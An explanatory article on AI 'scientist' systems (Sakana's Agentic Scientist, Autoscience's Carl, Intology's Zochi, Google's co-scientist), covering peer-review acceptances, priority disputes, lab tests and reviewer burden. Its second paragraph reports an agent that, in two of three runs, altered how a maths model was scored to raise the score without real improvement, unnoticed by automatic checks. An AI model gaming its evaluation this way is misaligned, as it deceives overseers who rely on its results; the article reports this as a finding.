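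Sakana AI's successor system, the Agentic Scientist, reached a main conference, but with people involved throughout. Lange and colleagues used a development version for a paper on training neural networks without backpropagation, the usual method of passing errors backwards through the network. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted the paper as a talk, with one strong accept, one weak accept and one weak reject. People chose the direction, set the rules and checked the references. Before submission they added 664 words (17.5% of the draft) and deleted 405 (10.7%). They also changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one to say that it performs on par. The conference was more demanding than the workshop that accepted v2's paper, but nobody had edited that paper, so the two acceptances are not directly comparable.

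The team also ran the system without supervision on 70 projects and found that newer models tended to get higher scores, though the scores came from the lenient Automated Reviewer. In a separate test, the system had to improve the training of a language model on mathematics problems. In two of its three runs, one of the agents changed how the model was scored, for instance by taking the most common of several answers instead of a single one. This raised the score without improving the training. Nobody had told the agent to leave the scoring alone, and the automatic checks missed the change. The researchers found it by reading the code afterwards.

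Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty, because a computer can check a proof line by line. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The proof was complete on October 18, and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, followed a day later, so confirming that it is correct does not require a referee's opinion. This is a far greater achievement than a workshop paper, and it shows that AI can produce important new research. However, mathematicians had already posed the question and settled what would count as an answer.

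AI laboratories' figures on how much AI contributes to their own research depend heavily on what they measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

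Anthropic was estimating who leads the work, while Google DeepMind was estimating how fast its models improve. AI could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up progress much if the slowest steps still depended on people or computing power. Google DeepMind's position may also be changing. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports on an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building newer models a major factor in the company's recent gains.

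## How Zochi, Carl and Google's AI co-scientist compare

Several companies presented AI researchers in early 2025. Like Sakana AI, the startups Autoscience and Intology submitted conference papers that their systems had largely written. Google's AI co-scientist produces hypotheses rather than papers, mostly in biomedicine, and scientists choose some of them to test in a laboratory.

| System | What people did | Who or what judged the result | Outcome |
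|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Chose ideas and drafts, edited nothing | Workshop reviewers | One of three papers scored high enough, with no final decision |
| Carl (Autoscience) | Approved steps, fixed citations and formatting, edited the first paper's text | Workshop reviewers and organisers | Three of four papers accepted |
| Zochi (Intology) | Chose the field, made figures, checked code, answered reviewers | Main-conference reviewers | One paper accepted |
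| AI co-scientist (Google) | Set questions, chose hypotheses, ran experiments | Laboratory tests | Several proposals worked in cells |

### Carl and the dispute over who was first

Autoscience announced its result before Sakana AI did. According to *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (AI News, March 3, 2025), Carl was the first AI system to write papers that passed double-blind peer review. ICLR's Tiny Papers track, which takes very short papers, had accepted them. Carl came up with the ideas, wrote and ran the code, and drafted the text. People told it to continue or stop at certain stages, to save computing power, and corrected its citations and formatting. For the first paper, they also helped write the related work section and polished the language. Autoscience says the later submissions did not need that help.

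Sakana AI answered in a footnote to its announcement, without naming Autoscience. It argued that people had written parts of the rival papers, and that the Tiny Papers track had lower requirements than most workshops. It added that reviewers had on average recommended rejecting those papers, but the track had accepted them because it aims to be inclusive.

In April, Buntz (2025) reported Autoscience's reply in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*. Autoscience replied that Carl had three of four papers accepted, against one of three for Sakana AI, and that Carl's papers had gone through a meta-review and had been submitted to standard workshops instead of one devoted to negative results. Autoscience also announced that an ICLR workshop had accepted a full-length paper by Carl, in which people had changed only citations and formatting.

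The comparison of acceptance rates is weak. If the two systems were equally good and the venues equally strict, so that the four acceptances fell at random among the seven papers, Carl would still get three or four of them 37% of the time (13 of the 35 possible ways). The point about the meta-review is better, since Sakana AI's paper never had one. Sakana AI's point about the scores is also good, because an acceptance against the reviewers' advice is little evidence of a paper's quality. The full-length paper partly answers the objection about the track.

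Who was first therefore depends on what counts as "fully" AI-generated and what counts as "peer-reviewed". Going by the dates of the announcements:

| Definition | First of these systems |
|---|---|
| A workshop accepts a paper that an AI system mostly wrote | Carl |
| Reviewers score an unedited AI paper above a workshop's threshold | The AI Scientist-v2 |
| A venue makes a final decision to accept an unedited AI paper | None of them |
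| A leading main conference accepts a paper from AI-led research | Zochi |

Sakana AI's "fully" also refers only to editing. Its team chose among ideas and drafts, which is not very different from telling Carl to continue or stop. Being first has some commercial value, and neither company has given up the claim. *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* (Buntz, 2026) reported that Autoscience was still calling Carl the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research when it raised the money in March 2026.

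### Zochi at a main conference

Intology's Zochi also began with workshop papers at ICLR 2025, one of which proposed an efficient way to adapt language models to new tasks. A LessWrong post, *An "AI researcher" has written a paper on optimizing AI architecture*, called the paper a possible milestone but cautioned that, unlike at Sakana AI, people had given the system feedback and edited the final paper.

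Later in 2025 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose annual meeting is the leading conference on language processing, accepted a Zochi paper on safety testing of language models into its main proceedings. Intology's announcement, *Zochi publishes a paper* (2025), puts the conference's acceptance rate for the previous year at 21.3%. The paper got a meta-review score of 4, which according to Intology put it in the top 8.2% of submissions. This was a much harder test than Sakana AI's workshop, and the conference completed the whole review process.

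Intology describes Zochi as the first AI system to "independently pass peer review" at a conference of this rank, but "independently" is too strong. By the company's account, people supplied only the general research area, and Zochi chose the direction, ran the experiments and wrote the text. But people made the figures, formatted the citations, corrected small errors, and checked all the results and code over several rounds of internal review. They also wrote the rebuttal, which is the reply to the reviewers' criticisms, without Zochi's help. A good rebuttal can change a reviewer's mind, so they deserve part of the credit for the paper's acceptance.

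Intology's checks make Zochi's paper more trustworthy but weaken the claim that the system worked autonomously. Sakana AI's paper would also have been better if someone at the company had found and fixed the mismatch between code and equation before submission, but then the AI would not have produced it alone. Intology does not say how many errors its people found in Zochi's code, or how many other projects Zochi had completed when the company picked this one. It submitted a single paper, which it considered valuable enough to publish. One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate (the 95% confidence interval starts at 2.5%), even before accounting for how the company selected the paper.

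### How the AI co-scientist works

Google Research introduced the AI co-scientist in February 2025, and *Nature* published the full account in May 2026. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that all run on Google's Gemini models but have different jobs. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, criticism or ideas along the way.

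A supervisor agent divides up the work. The generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate between scientists. The proximity agent groups similar proposals so that the system does not explore the same idea repeatedly. The reflection agent checks whether each proposal is sound and new. When the team tested the system's parts separately, they found that this agent needed web search to filter out ideas that looked new but were implausible.

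The ranking agent then compares the hypotheses in pairs, as if they were players in a tournament. Each has an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating R that meets one with rating Q has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Q − R)/400))

and its rating afterwards is

new R = R + K(S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move the rating. A hypothesis rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of the time, so it gains little by winning and loses a lot by losing. The evolution agent combines and improves the leading hypotheses and enters the new versions in the tournament. The meta-review agent (no relation to a conference's meta-review) looks for recurring criticisms, passes them to the other agents and writes up the final proposals.

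Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose the longer the system ran, but they reflect the judgments of a ranking agent that is itself part of the system. Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to rank the co-scientist's answers against those of three ordinary language models on 11 problems the experts had set. The co-scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), only slightly better than the 2.5 that random ranking would give. The experts rated it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. The team says larger studies are necessary.

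### What the laboratory tests found

Experiments were the more important test. In one set, the co-scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Cancer specialists picked five of its 30 highest-ranked suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The most potent, binimetinib, is an approved treatment for melanoma, a skin cancer. An earlier trial had found that it did little on its own for leukaemia patients who had already had many treatments. The co-scientist suggested giving it at the start of treatment instead.

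The team then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table gives the concentration that halved the growth of each cell type, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia, for comparison) | 180 |
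| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Of the four kinds of leukaemia cell, only KG-1a showed the 18-fold gap from the comparison cells that Gottweis and colleagues stress. That gap suggests that a dose could kill the cancer and spare other cells. HL-60 and MOLM-13 needed several times the dose that affected the comparison cells, so a dose high enough to treat them would harm the other cells first.

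The system also proposed seven drug combinations. In most of them, the drugs worked better together than separately in MOLM-13 cells, but in KG-1a cells some of the drugs interfered with each other.

The co-scientist proposed proteins that control which genes are active as drug targets for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Experts chose three of its 15 top-ranked proposals, according to *AI co scientist an agent that generates research hypotheses aiding drug discovery*. Drugs aimed at two of the three reduced scarring in organoids, small lumps of liver tissue grown from human cells, and were not toxic to them. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved as a cancer treatment.

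These results provide evidence that reviewers' scores cannot, because they measure directly whether a drug inhibits the cells. But the success rates reflect the work of both the system and the experts. Measuring how much the co-scientist added for leukaemia would require testing drugs that the same specialists had picked without it. Gottweis and colleagues also warn that drugs that work in cells may not work in patients.

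### The bacterial hypothesis

The best-known test concerned gene transfer between bacteria. Certain pieces of DNA can spread from one bacterium to another, carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. They build their own protein shell but lack a tail, which viruses use to inject DNA into a cell. Tails usually fit only certain bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same pieces of DNA turned up in quite different species. After years of work, José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had found that the shells attach to tails from various viruses, and that each kind of tail lets the DNA enter different hosts.

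The team had not yet published this when Penadés asked the co-scientist the question in 2024. Within two days the system returned five explanations, and the one it ranked first matched the team's own. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines AI agents and the new validation bottleneck in science* recounts that Penadés suspected someone had got into his computer and wrote to Google, which confirmed that the system had not seen his results. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* adds that the findings were unpublished because of a pending patent, and that the models had received only the research question, the introduction and the reference list.

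The objection is that the references given to Google's AI co-scientist contained much of the answer. New Scientist reported in 2025 that they included a 2023 paper by Penadés's group on how these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. The group then thought that the shells could only use tails from a virus infecting the same cell. It later discovered that they could also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés replied that all the parts of the answer were already in print, but separately, and that the system had put them together.

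Both sides are largely right. Connecting published facts that specialists had not connected is a real contribution, and much good science consists of it. But it is a smaller step than the early headlines implied, and the people who framed the question already knew the answer. Comparing two days with several years is also misleading, because the team spent much of that time proving the idea with experiments, which would have been necessary even if they had started with the hypothesis.

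Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she was not surprised an AI could combine existing information in this way. She was more concerned that the work took so much computing power that other scientists could repeat it only by working with Google. Access has widened somewhat since May 2026, when Google began offering the system to individual researchers as a tool called Hypothesis Generation, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026). The Imperial team's laboratory study has also appeared in a journal, which supports the biology but is not an outside replication of the AI test. Penadés and Costa also co-wrote the *Nature* article.

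### Whether companies should submit such papers

Google's collaborators agreed to spend their time on its hypotheses, but conference reviewers may not have had that choice. Sakana AI asked permission first, and its reviewers could opt out. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that Carl's reviewers did not know an AI system had written the papers. AI News's account of Autoscience's announcement mentions no request to the organisers. Autoscience withdrew the papers after they were accepted, explaining that conferences might need time to write rules. Intology's announcement does not mention permission either. Autoscience and Intology may still have asked, but of the three companies only Sakana AI described an agreement made in advance.

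Withdrawing a paper after review keeps it out of the scientific record, but volunteer reviewers have already spent time on it. If three reviewers spend two hours each on a paper, a hundred machine-written papers take up 600 hours of unpaid work. At Jeff Clune's estimate of $140 a paper, the company that submitted them would have spent $14,000.

Autoscience argues that legitimate results belong in the public record wherever they come from, as long as readers can tell machine work from human work. Intology likewise wants people to judge a contribution by its substance. This is a good argument for publishing sound results, but it doesn't settle who should check that they are sound. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz in 2025 that his company sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read. A developer in that position should not expect volunteers to read them instead.

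Asking permission may bias the experiment, since reviewers who know that a machine wrote a paper may judge it more harshly. Sakana AI handled this fairly well by warning reviewers without identifying the papers. That works for three papers and a willing organiser, but not for large numbers of undisclosed papers. Yanan Sui, the ICLR workshop chair, told Scientific American that AI-written papers would probably greatly increase the pressure on peer review. He said authors must disclose how they used AI, but conferences and journals usually have no reliable way to detect it.

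In March 2026, the month it published the article on The AI Scientist, *Nature* ran an editorial that raised concerns about overload, credit and training. Companies already differ on credit. Sakana AI put its system's name on the author line, whereas Intology listed people as the authors and recommends thanking AI systems in the acknowledgements. Training is a concern because many students learn to do research by writing a first workshop paper, which a machine can now produce in a day. Critics who spoke to Undark feared that such systems could displace the next generation of scientists.

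Clune, who led the Sakana AI study, told Scientific American that in the very short term there will be "a lot of slop and garbage" for peer review to deal with. Later, he expects AI systems to become far better at science than people and to bring rapid advances, with humans acting as curators. Liakata disagrees about the long term, and thinks the future lies in people scrutinising and contributing to the machines' work. Under either view, much the same precautions are needed now, because someone has to separate good papers from bad ones.

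STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already rewritten its rules. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work.

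In November 2026 the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for its two previous editions. The increase does not show how many papers AI wrote, since AI also helps people finish sound work of their own faster. The test proposed in the video is whether the author understands the paper, whoever or whatever wrote it, and a company with more papers than it can read would struggle to pass. This test does little to help reviewers, who still have to check whether the work is correct.
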